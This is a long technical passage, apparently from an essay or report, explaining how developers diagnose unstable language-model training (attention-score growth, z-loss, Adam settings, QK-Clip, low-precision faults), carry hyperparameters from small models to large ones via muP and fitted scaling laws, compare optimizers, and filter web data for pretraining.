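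The details in these accounts are more credible than the general claims. It was unflattering for OpenAI to disclose that its engineers had voted the true cause of their bug into last place, and Imbue had little to gain from giving its scripts away. Readers can't allow for motive in the anonymous stories, because the person behind a rumour about Llama 4, for example, might work for Meta or for a competitor.

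### A short list of faults, or new ones each time

At least three companies have met the same fault in large training runs, and its remedy can be stated in a sentence. Imbue's training once became slower and slower because hundreds of machines were clearing unused memory at slightly different moments, as ByteDance's had in the MegaScale run. Frankle had "seen the exact same thing" at Databricks, and Albrecht supposed that it was common knowledge by 2024. The remedy is to make all the machines clear their memory at the same moment or not at all. If Dwarkesh's source is right that every new scale brings new faults, experienced people will stay permanently scarce, but this case is some evidence against that.

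Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, made a similar claim about the whole subject in *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs* (2024), a quick note on what Chintala considered fairly common knowledge among engineers who work at that scale. Its three parts cover fitting the model and its data onto the chips, moving information between them quickly, and recovering from failures. Chintala wrote it because François Fleuret, a well-known machine-learning researcher, had admitted to having "absolutely no clue" how anyone did it. Knowledge that is common within a small group can evidently be unknown to able people just outside it, though in this case a question on social media was enough to get the outline.

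Frankle said that even a new driver brings new errors. New training methods do too. When laboratories began training models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, they used one program to generate the answers and another to do the training. According to Dwarkesh's source, small differences in how the two programs calculate can bias the result. A team that had only done pretraining would not have encountered this problem.

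Many of these accounts don't separate the effects of a cluster's size from those of its new hardware. OpenAI, Microsoft and Imbue all used new hardware on large clusters, so their troubles can't be attributed to size alone. The GPT-4.5 team said that failures were frequent early in the run and dropped significantly later, as the engineers came to understand the machines. This suggests that newness caused a good part of the trouble, so a developer using older chips should need fewer experienced staff.

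Some of the worst faults in Dwarkesh's notes are also easy to test for once somebody has described them. An engineer can check for a leak from later tokens by changing the last token of a passage and seeing whether the model's earlier predictions change. The engineer can check for a biased sum by repeating it in 32-bit arithmetic. Neither check would reliably have caught OpenAI's summation bug, which appeared only when unusual data triggered a rarely used code path.

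## Experiments on why training becomes unstable

An operator who changes three settings to save a large run can't tell which change worked. Finding out means training repeatedly and changing one setting at a time, which is practical only with small models, and these rarely fail the way large ones do. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, made small models fail by raising the learning rate. Larger models become unstable at lower learning rates, so a small model at an unusually high rate can show the same faults as a large one at a normal rate.

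They trained each design at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and summarised the results in one number, the learning-rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over the rates of [min(L, L₀) − L*]

Here L is the final loss at a given rate, L₀ the loss before training and L* the best loss at any of the rates. Suppose L₀ is 10.4 and L* is 3.0. A design that diverges at three of the seven rates, and at the other four ends an average of 0.15 above L*, has a sensitivity of (3 × 7.4 + 4 × 0.15) / 7, or about 3.3. A design that ends an average of 0.2 above L* across all seven rates has a sensitivity of 0.2. The second design is much safer for a team that, like the one behind Apertus, can't afford to try many rates at full size.

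### Attention scores that grow too large

One of the faults they reproduced was already known from an image model with 22 billion parameters. In attention, the model computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can look back at, and scores each pair as

z = q · k / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. It then gives each token a weight in proportion to e^z. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27%. If the numbers in all the queries and keys double, the scores quadruple to 8 and 4, and the weights become 98% and 2%. After another doubling, the second token gets about one ten-millionth of the weight. The model can then attend to only one token, and small corrections to the scores no longer change anything.

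QK-Norm, the change that ended Marin's spikes, rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them, so growing weights can't inflate the attention scores. Wortsman and colleagues used it to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3. When they left it out, the highest usable learning rate fell as models grew. They still needed QK-Norm when they applied a rule for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones.

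They also used the mechanism to forecast whether a larger model would diverge. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged. From the scores in smaller models, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained it, it diverged, with a largest score close to the predicted one. Separately, they forced large scores on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss worsened at scores of around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with all its layers removed, which can predict each token only from the one before. This is direct evidence, which no logbook can provide, that large scores cause the loss to worsen. Marin's engineers had to guess whether their run needed QK-Norm, but they might have been able to tell from a plot of attention scores against model size.

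### Output scores that drift

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score y, and the probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^y over the whole vocabulary. If every score falls by 100, the probabilities stay the same, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the drift. In a model of just 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, the scores became extremely negative late in training and the run became unstable.

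The remedy is the z-loss, which PaLM's engineers had used. It adds a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss. The penalty is negligible when log Z is −1, but at −100 it adds 1, which is a lot when the loss is around 2 or 3. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, also prevented the drift in the larger models that Wortsman and colleagues tested.

The penalty's formula is easy to copy, but Trinity's engineers still had trouble with it. Sirovatka and colleagues planned to use the standard weight of 0.0001, but a bug in their code set it to zero. When they saw that the largest scores kept growing, they switched the penalty on mid-run, but they had to cut its weight to 0.000001 because larger values destabilised the model. Wortsman and colleagues had applied the penalty from the first step, so their experiments did not test adding it late.

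### Two faults in Adam's update

Adam, for years the standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average v of each parameter's gradient and another, u, of the squared gradient. It changes the parameter by the learning rate times

Δ = v / (√u + ε)

The division gives every parameter a step of similar size, whether its gradients are large or small. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, Δ is 0.99, but at 10⁻⁸ it is 0.5 and at 10⁻⁹ only 0.09, so a parameter whose gradients are much smaller than ε almost stops learning.

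Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models grow and learning rates rise. In their 4.8-billion-parameter model, at a learning rate of 0.3, gradients fell to about the size of ε, a small constant in the Adam optimizer. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge. The researchers found this fault, which no operator had reported, by plotting how quantities inside the model changed with size. *DeepSeek-V4* lists an ε of 10⁻²⁰ for the parts of the model that Adam trains.

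The other fault arises when u is out of date. After each step, Adam replaces u with β₂u + (1 − β₂)g², where g is the new gradient. At β₂ = 0.999, u averages over roughly the last thousand steps, and at 0.95, over roughly the last twenty. Suppose a parameter's gradient suddenly becomes a hundred times larger and stays there. With β₂ at 0.999 and a typical setting for v, Adam's steps grow to 6.6 times their normal size within a dozen updates, because the old, small gradients still dominate u. With β₂ at 0.95, the steps never exceed 1.1 times their normal size.

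*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) traces loss spikes to this lag. Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates, and a lower β₂ prevented them. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a similar mechanism and notes that many developers of large language models already set β₂ to 0.95 or less. This has not eliminated spikes, and DeepSeek-V4's training was unstable even with β₂ at 0.95.

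The shape of the loss may be part of the explanation. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½λx², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. Curvature tends to rise during training until it crosses this limit. The loss then jumps, and the parameters move to a flatter region where training can continue. Adam has a similar limit, and a low β₂ lets it shrink its steps before a spike develops. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* concludes that curvature and the lag in u probably act together, and that nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

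These sudden spikes, which appear often in the logbooks, are less well understood than the slow divergence that Wortsman and colleagues studied in their own experiments. They are also harder to study in small, inexpensive runs. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) compares four models. The 546-billion-parameter model had prominent spikes and the 65-billion model had moderate instability, while the 30-billion and 7-billion models showed no explosive divergence. The paper attributes the instability to the Adam optimizer because every large run until then had used it, but runs with another optimizer, Muon, have since had spikes too.

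### Moonshot's clipping rule

The Muon optimizer adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, with equal strength in every direction, whereas Adam typically concentrates its updates in a few. Muon needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss, but attention scores explode more often. The Chinese company Moonshot saw this in a 53-billion-parameter test model, where the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Its engineers suspect that Muon's updates are more likely to reinforce directions that are already strong in the weights. Attention multiplies two weight matrices, which would amplify the effect.

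*Kimi K2* (2025) describes their remedy, QK-Clip. After each training step, the software looks at every attention head, one of the many units that compute attention in parallel, and takes its largest score S. If S is above a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the software shrinks the matrices that produce that head's queries and keys:

γ = τ / S, W_q ← √γ × W_q, W_k ← √γ × W_k

If S is 400, γ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. Halving both matrices cuts the same token pair's score to 400 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 100. The software doesn't change heads below the threshold. Kimi K2's attention heads also all share a positional key, so the software leaves that key unchanged and multiplies the corresponding part of the query by γ rather than its square root.

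Moonshot trained Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and published the loss at every step except the first few. The rule affected 12.7% of the heads during the first 70,000 steps and none after that. In a 3-billion-parameter test with a much stricter threshold of 30, the rule made almost no difference to the loss. Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without the rule, so we can't tell from the smooth curve how many spikes it prevented. Judging by the 53-billion-parameter run, the scores would probably have exploded without it.

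*QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that QK-Norm can work with the attention design used in Kimi K2, although *Kimi K2* states that it can't. That design saves memory by storing compressed keys and never rebuilding the full ones while generating text. Normalising a key means multiplying it by fixed weights and dividing it by one number. The software can apply the weights to the query instead and store the number beside the compressed key. This made generation less than 2% slower. In models of 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, QK-Norm gave a lower loss than QK-Clip and an average test score of 46.3 against 44.8. At a deliberately excessive learning rate, the QK-Clip run broke down at step 884, while the QK-Norm run did not break down. Han and colleagues caution that results from models this small can't show which method is better at the frontier. But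 Moonshot's experts had believed in a restriction that did not exist, just as the laser builders had wrongly believed that their electrodes needed fine machining.

Other developers were able to use Moonshot's rule, QK-Clip, without visiting the company. *Motif 3* (2026) reports applying it from the published description, with changes to suit a different arrangement of attention heads. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that Nvidia's open training code supported QK-Clip by March 2026, eight months after Moonshot's report.

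### Fewer bits and late failures

Using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers makes training faster and saves memory, but a few very large values can make the calculation inaccurate. Software scales each group of numbers so that the largest fits the format, which can round the small ones to zero. SwiGLU, a component of most current models, is a main source of large values. It multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. *PowLU* (2026) shows that SwiGLU's output can grow with the square of the input, so an input of 30 gives about 900.

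Such faults may take a long time to appear. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites a 7-billion-parameter model that began to diverge only after 200 billion tokens of 8-bit training. The 8-bit trial in the smaller Apertus run lasted longer before it failed, so a test of 100 billion tokens would have missed the fault in both models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues later found that moving the model's normalisation layers greatly reduced the extreme values and made 8-bit training more stable.

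Experiments with 4-bit training have only begun to find the causes of instability. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) switched an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits one calculation at a time. Most of the damage came from the step that computes corrections to the weights. Applying a fixed rotation to the numbers, which spreads out large values, helped, but rounding up or down at random, a common way to avoid bias, did not.

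*Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) identifies a different cause. Training uses each matrix once as it stands and once with its rows and columns swapped. If the software scales numbers in groups along a row, the swap puts each number in a new group, where it may round differently. Square blocks contain the same numbers after the swap, and using them made training much more stable. Random rounding did help in these experiments. The tests covered models of up to 30 billion parameters but no more than 100 billion tokens, so they don't rule out the kind of late failure seen in 8-bit training.

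Muon has its own precision problem. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes sharp spikes while training a mixture-of-experts model on over 17 trillion tokens. The spikes often disappeared when the engineers restarted from a nearby checkpoint. Simulations pointed to rounding errors in Muon's central calculation, which ran in BF16. The engineers switched only that calculation to FP16, which keeps more digits, and the spikes did not return. Operators had learned to avoid FP16 after OPT and BLOOM, so someone who knew that rule but not the reason for it would probably not have tried this.

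### Remedies that failed in mixture-of-experts models

The router in a mixture-of-experts model scores the experts for each token, and its scores can also drift. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) gives the usual penalty, which is the z-loss again:

average over tokens of (log Σ e^(xⱼ))²

where xⱼ is the token's score for expert j. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) shows that this can fail to keep the experts in use. Its model had 512 experts and chose 26 for each token. With the z-loss alone, one layer was effectively using only 28 of them. The busiest expert there had 19.69 times its fair share of tokens, which is 512 divided by 26, so every token went to it. Adding a small penalty for uneven loads raised the effective number to 474. But the loss improved only from 4.16 to 4.12, so anyone watching just the loss could easily have missed that most of the layer was idle.

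Trinity Large had a similar collapse at full size, although its experts seemed balanced at first. Its engineers lowered the learning rate, removed weight decay from the normalisation parameters and raised a constant that guards against rounding errors. Each change helped for a while, but the collapse came back. Short of time, they made six changes at once, including their new balancing rule, which they had tested only briefly on very small models. The run recovered, but Sirovatka and colleagues say they don't know which changes mattered. They had trained two smaller Trinity models first, but those used 8 of 128 experts for each token, or one in 16, whereas the large model used one in 64. Using a smaller share of the experts probably made routing harder, and the engineers hadn't tested this in the smaller Trinity models.

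The Step 3.5 Flash engineers found a fault that did not show in the loss. In the last layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew explosively while the others stayed normal. The engineers first tried a rule similar to Moonshot's, shrinking an expert's weights whenever its outputs became too large, but they applied it to saved checkpoints rather than at every step. This only delayed the growth, whereas clipping the values inside the experts stopped it. *InfiX-V1* also describes clipping extreme values in the last layers. DeepSeek-V4's engineers capped the values at 10. They also chose experts in advance, which made training about 20% slower while it was switched on. Both measures worked, but DeepSeek calls the full explanation "an open question for now".

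### Predicting faults at full size

A newcomer can now learn about QK-Norm, the z-loss, a lower β₂ and Moonshot's clipping rule from public papers, and can often apply them by changing a line in a configuration file. Papers and software have largely codified this part of the operators' know-how in a few years, whereas repeating the sapphire measurement took two decades. Public software can also spread poor choices. Wortsman and colleagues noted that PyTorch's version of Adam ties weight decay to the learning rate, against the advice of the researchers who proposed that form of weight decay. They found in their tests that the coupling made the result more sensitive to the learning rate.

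Small tests predict a fault best when somebody already knows what to measure. *MSign* (2026) reproduces one kind of collapse in models from 5 million to 3 billion parameters and prevents it in all of them. For less familiar faults, engineers have to monitor many quantities and notice which one looks abnormal. On 4,096 GPUs, Step 3.5 Flash's monitoring produced nearly 6 million messages per training step, and its engineers had to build a separate system to collect them without slowing the run. They recommend watching the ratio between the largest and the median expert output. Visitors to an experienced laboratory might once have picked up this kind of advice in person, and now it is published.

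But new designs keep creating new faults. Normally each layer of a model adds its result to the signal it receives and passes the sum on. Hyper-connections, a recent alternative, carry several parallel signals and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek used them in a 27-billion-parameter model, and the loss surged at around step 12,000. The mixing multiplies from layer to layer, so a gain of just 14% at each of 60 successive mixings would amplify a signal about 2,600 times. They measured peak amplification of 3,000 times. Their remedy forces every row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to 1, with no negative entries, so each output is a weighted average of the inputs, however many layers the signal crosses.

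DeepSeek used the corrected design in DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its engineers then had to deal with instability from the model's mixture-of-experts layers.

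## Experiments on carrying settings from small models to large ones

Public papers now describe most of the known remedies for unstable training, but a team still has to choose a learning rate before it launches a large run. Trying seven rates, as Wortsman and colleagues did with small models, would take over 40 million GPU-hours for a model like the larger Apertus. Developers instead tune small models and use a rule to carry the settings over to the large one, a method called hyperparameter transfer. They can derive the rule from the arithmetic inside the network or fit a formula to the results of many small runs.

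### Why the best learning rate changes with width

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the paper that made the first approach practical, uses simple image classifiers to demonstrate the problem. Widening the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, from 256 to 8,192 units shifted the best learning rate by a factor of about ten. The widest network trained very badly or diverged at the rate that was best for the narrowest. The same problem occurred in transformers, the networks behind language models.

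The cause is the way sums grow. Each unit in a hidden layer of width n computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are inputs of typical size 1 and the w's are weights. Before training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of n. Standard software therefore draws the starting weights with a variance of 1/n, which keeps y at about 1 for any width.

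The weight changes made in training depend on the inputs rather than being random, so they mostly push y in the same direction, and their combined effect grows in proportion to the width n. Since Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, one step can change y by about nη. With η at 0.001, that is 0.26 at a width of 256 but 8.2 at a width of 8,192, far more than y's original value of about 1. Dividing the learning rate by 32 at the larger width brings the change back to 0.26.

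Lowering the rate for the whole model would instead make the embeddings learn too slowly. The embedding layer looks up one vector for each token and doesn't sum over the width, so each step changes its numbers by about η in any model. At a rate 32 times lower, the wide model's embeddings would change 32 times more slowly.

### A rule for each layer

Maximal update parametrization (μP) gives each kind of layer its own rule for adjusting settings, so that every layer changes as much as it safely can at any width. The table shows how to adjust settings that work at a width of 256 for a width of 8,192.

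| Part of the model | Variance of starting weights | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divide by 32 | Divide by 32 |
| Output layer | Divide by 1,024 | Divide by 32 |

Standard practice leaves all the learning rates unchanged and divides the output layer's variance by only 32. A developer can get μP's result for the output layer by dividing its scores by 32, without changing its weights or learning rate. μP's last change is in attention, where it divides the product of query and key by the length of the vectors, d, instead of by the square root of d. It does this because training makes queries and keys resemble each other, so their product grows in proportion to d.

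With these rules, the best learning rate for an image classifier was the same at width 128 as at width 8,192. Wider networks also did at least as well as narrower ones at the same settings, which was not true under standard practice.

The researchers then tried the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They shrank the width to 256, which left 40 million parameters, and trained this small model 467 times with random settings. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion. The full model used 300 billion. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the search cost

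40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion)

or about 6.5% of the full run. A fifth of the small runs diverged, which at that size hardly mattered.

The resulting model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model retrained with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on tests as the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. But the comparison was flawed because the retrained model used an older method of encoding token positions by mistake. The tuned model kept diverging in FP16 until the researchers traced the problem to gradients too small for the format and switched to 32-bit numbers. They suspected that the search had picked more aggressive settings than people usually dare to use. The transferred settings worked at full size, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

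### Depth

μP does not fully cover models with more layers. *Tensor Programs V* found that the best starting scale for the weights changed with depth, although the learning rate transferred fairly well. A deeper model adds more results to the signal that passes through its layers. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested rules of the form

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) × F(hₗ)

where h is the signal, F the calculation in a layer and L the number of layers. If the layers' contributions were unrelated, their sum would grow with the square root of L, and an α of 0.5 would keep it steady. If they all pushed the same way, α would have to be 1. Going from 2 layers to 128 then means dividing each contribution by 64 instead of 8.

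Only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable from 2 layers to 128. The full set of rules, called CompleteP, also adjusts weight decay and Adam's ε. In models of 1.9 billion parameters, it needed 11.8% less compute than μP at the most efficient shape and 34.4% less at 179 layers. Most developers would save closer to 11.8%, since few build models that deep and narrow.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), which builds on CompleteP, found that settings seem to transfer across depth for every α from 0.5 to 1. Earlier theorists had argued that they could not transfer under any α. The experts agree that each layer's contribution must shrink in deeper models, but they disagree about the exponent α.

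### Weight decay as a memory

In PyTorch's version of AdamW, the most common form of Adam, each step changes a weight w by the rule

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × (Adam's step)

where λ is the weight decay. Any change to a weight fades to 37% of its size after about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η at 0.001 and λ at 0.1, the model's weights mostly reflect the last 10,000 steps. Widening the hidden layers 32-fold under μP cuts their learning rate to 0.00003, which stretches this memory to 320,000 steps. In a shorter run, weight decay would then do very little.

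To keep the timescale the same, λ has to rise as η falls, in this case to 3.2. CompleteP includes this adjustment. *Tensor Programs V* had listed weight decay among the settings that don't transfer and advised against changing it with width. That advice keeps the timescale steady only if the software applies decay independently of the learning rate, which PyTorch does not do. An engineer who followed it in PyTorch would have got the wrong timescale without any error message.

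Weight decay matters more as a run goes on. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and Aitchison and by Fan and colleagues which found that μP helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay. The right amount is still uncertain. In the experiments in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026), weight decay made the loss at larger widths easier to predict, but it also made errors in the learning rate more harmful when the amount of data grew with the model.

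### Batch size and training length

The theory behind μP assumes that the amount of data is fixed and that the number of training steps is small compared with the model's width. Real runs have far more steps than units of width, and larger models usually get more data, so Kalra and Barkeshli asked why the method works at all. In the models they studied, μP differs from standard practice in four ways, and they trained all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from its faster learning rate for the embeddings. When they added this change to a standard model and reduced the learning rate of its other layers in proportion to width, its settings transferred about as well as with μP.

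Under an older rule of thumb, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large calls for twice the rate. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) recovers this rule mathematically and finds that many combinations of batch size, learning rate and momentum come close to the best result if developers tune them together. This helps explain how teams with quite different settings can all produce good models.

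### Fitting a formula to thousands of runs

The second approach skips the theory. Developers train many small models, record the best settings for each, and fit a power law to the results. DeepSeek did this for its first language model in 2024, and made both settings depend only on training compute C:

learning rate = 0.3188 × C^(−0.125), batch size = 0.292 × C^0.3271

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did it on a much larger scale at the Chinese company StepFun. They trained 3,700 models on a total of about 100 trillion tokens, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Their Step Law separates the number of parameters N from the number of tokens D:

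learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307, batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

The Step Law paper reports a test on a case left out of the fit, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. This model was trained 120 times with different settings to find the real optimum. The Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens, while DeepSeek's law gives about 0.0008 and 1.8 million. The loss at the Step Law's settings was within 0.1% of the best, and the loss at DeepSeek's settings was 0.9% above the best.

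The test favoured the Step Law because Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate almost to zero by the end of each run. Many earlier developers lowered it only to a tenth of its peak, which makes a lower peak look best. The formula also stayed accurate, with errors below 0.5%, when the team changed the data or used mixture-of-experts models. But a run like Apertus has 70 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study and 150 times as many tokens.

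*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) presents a scaling law that treats the number of steps and the batch size separately. Researchers can fit it using runs with poorly chosen batch sizes, so they need far fewer runs than the thousands that some laws require.

### Comparisons in 2026

Zhou and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, compared the two approaches directly. They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on about 120 billion tokens, and extrapolated to 500 billion tokens. For the transfer approach, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter model by trying seven learning rates and seven starting scales, using an extended μP that also covers depth, weight decay and training length. They then used each method to train models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

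The fitted law gave better results both times, even though the 4-billion-parameter model differed from the small one only in width, the case μP was designed for. After a final stage of training on better data, that model scored 43.5% with the fitted settings and 42.2% with the transferred ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap on a Chinese equivalent was 2.2 points. These differences are small and come from one run per method, so an unlucky seed could account for part of them, but the fitted model was also ahead through most of training.

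QK-Norm, the change that rescued Marin's run, may explain why μP helped so little. Models with standard settings did not show the growing internal values that μP is meant to prevent. When Zhou and colleagues took QK-Norm out of the calculation, the attention scores grew with width, as the older theory predicts. They also tuned the learning rate separately for embeddings, hidden layers, output layer and router, and gained almost nothing. That is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding about embeddings, unless the benefit depends on the model's design.

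Fitted laws disagree with one another. Zhou and colleagues found that the best learning rate is proportional to N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35). Ten times more data therefore cuts the rate by more than half under their law but doubles it under the Step Law. Batch size explains part of the difference. The Step Law increases the batch 3.7-fold for ten times the data, and by the square-root rule that alone would raise the learning rate 1.9-fold. Zhou and colleagues kept the batch fixed. They also measured the loss while the learning rate was still at its peak, before the final decay. The two laws agree better when both the model and the data are ten times larger. The Step Law then divides the rate by 2.5, and Zhou and colleagues' law divides it by 3.7.

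The power laws may also be inexact. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, trained models of 22 million to 707 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. At the larger scales, the best learning rate was higher than a straight-line extrapolation predicted. The effective learning rate, which measures how much each step changes the direction of the weights, followed a much straighter line because it accounts for the size of the weights.

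They also calculated how much extra compute it would take to make up for a bad forecast. In the worst case they list, they extrapolated the ordinary learning rate from two short trials of 5 billion and 8 billion tokens. The full run's loss was only 0.007 above the best, but making up the difference would have taken 17% more compute. Extrapolating the effective rate from the same trials reduced the extra compute to 1.2%. The 0.9% error in the Step Law comparison, on a loss between 2 and 3, is a gap of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, several times larger than 0.007.

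These forecasts came from short runs of the full-size model, a method that is accurate but uses a lot of compute. At the size of Apertus, two such trials would take hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours for every learning rate tried. Forecasts from smaller models were less reliable. When the trials amounted to about a fifth of the full run, these forecasts led to 2.2% extra compute with the effective rate and 7.9% with the ordinary one.

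### Optimizers that beat a badly tuned rival

Differences in tuning also distort published research. Several papers had reported that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that AdamW had been tuned less carefully than its rivals. They compared eleven optimizers on models of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about 500 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time, kept whatever helped and repeated this until nothing improved. They used the results to forecast settings for the largest model.

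Many of the earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, correcting only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

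Giving every optimizer the same settings also makes the comparison unfair. Lion, a newer optimizer, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimizers before their runs finish can also mislead, because their ranking sometimes changed as the learning rate fell near the end.

Semenov and colleagues also set out to compare the optimizers fairly, at about the same time, but ranked them differently. In their tests, Muon did worse than two variants of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute the different ranking mostly to the Semenov group's much smaller batches, and partly to learning rates carried over from smaller models.

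A 10% gain would still be worth having in a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, and Moonshot chose Muon for Kimi K2. Results from models this small can't show whether the advantage keeps shrinking. But the twofold gain from changing one learning rate is among the clearest measurements of the value of tuning. A team that copied the GPT-3 recipe for that small model would have needed twice as much compute as a team that tuned the learning rate.

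### Choices that still need judgement

A newcomer can now look up how to change the learning rate and starting weights with width, how to scale each layer's contribution with depth, and roughly how large a batch to use. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a 2026 review, puts the adjustments for width and depth in a single table. There is also free software for μP and CompleteP. Reka launched its large models after only a few short trials, and a team in the same position today would have a formula to start from.

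Applying the rules correctly takes some care. Dey and colleagues thank other researchers for finding errors in their published table and official code. To check the code, *Tensor Programs V* recommends training models of several widths for a few steps and measuring the typical size of the numbers in each layer. If the numbers grow or shrink steadily with width, the code is wrong. The paper also suggests that the small model have a width of at least 256, at least four layers and at least 5,000 training steps, with attention vectors of at least 32 numbers even when everything else shrinks.

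There is no formula for how much risk to take when choosing a learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that loss rises steeply when the rate is too high and only gradually when it is too low. A team with only one chance at a large run therefore has good reason to choose a rate below the forecast. The Apertus engineers suspect that they set theirs too low. A team that has done several large runs knows how far off its earlier forecasts were and can leave a smaller margin.

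A fitted law also applies only to the training recipe that produced it. Li and colleagues used AdamW, so a developer who switches to Muon has to run new trials. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on a model with 80 billion parameters, describes such trials on models of about 5 billion and 10 billion parameters. The result depended strongly on the text used to measure the loss and the form of equation chosen. The engineers' law gave a learning rate of 0.00051. A formula from the developers of Laguna, another model trained with Muon, gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for a different schedule. This was the only explicit learning-rate formula the AliceAI engineers found in the public reports they reviewed.

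## Experiments on choosing, filtering and ordering training data

Developers have to decide what to remove from the raw web, how strict a quality filter to set, in what proportions to mix web text with code, mathematics and other sources, and which data to save for annealing. Any of these choices would fit in a configuration file, but it is difficult to find out which options are better.

### Setting a quality filter

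Most public datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens from it and ran 416 experiments, varying the data while keeping the training recipe fixed at each model size. Their best filter was a small classifier trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them good text and half ordinary web pages. They scored every page with it and trained models with 7 billion parameters on the highest-scoring pages. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the models averaged 41.0 with the top 10% of pages, 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%.

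The choice of examples of good text mattered more than the cutoff. Using Wikipedia for the examples gave a score of only 35.7. The best examples were instructions with answers, of the kind used to train chatbots, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Human judgements of quality were of little use for picking training text, so they would have been a poor substitute for the experiments.

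The filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it and some added code and mathematics data scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66%.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face built a filter for educational text, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and told it to look for school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and applied it to FineWeb, their collection of 15 trillion tokens. They tried several cutoffs and chose 3 as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and other tests such as HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene.

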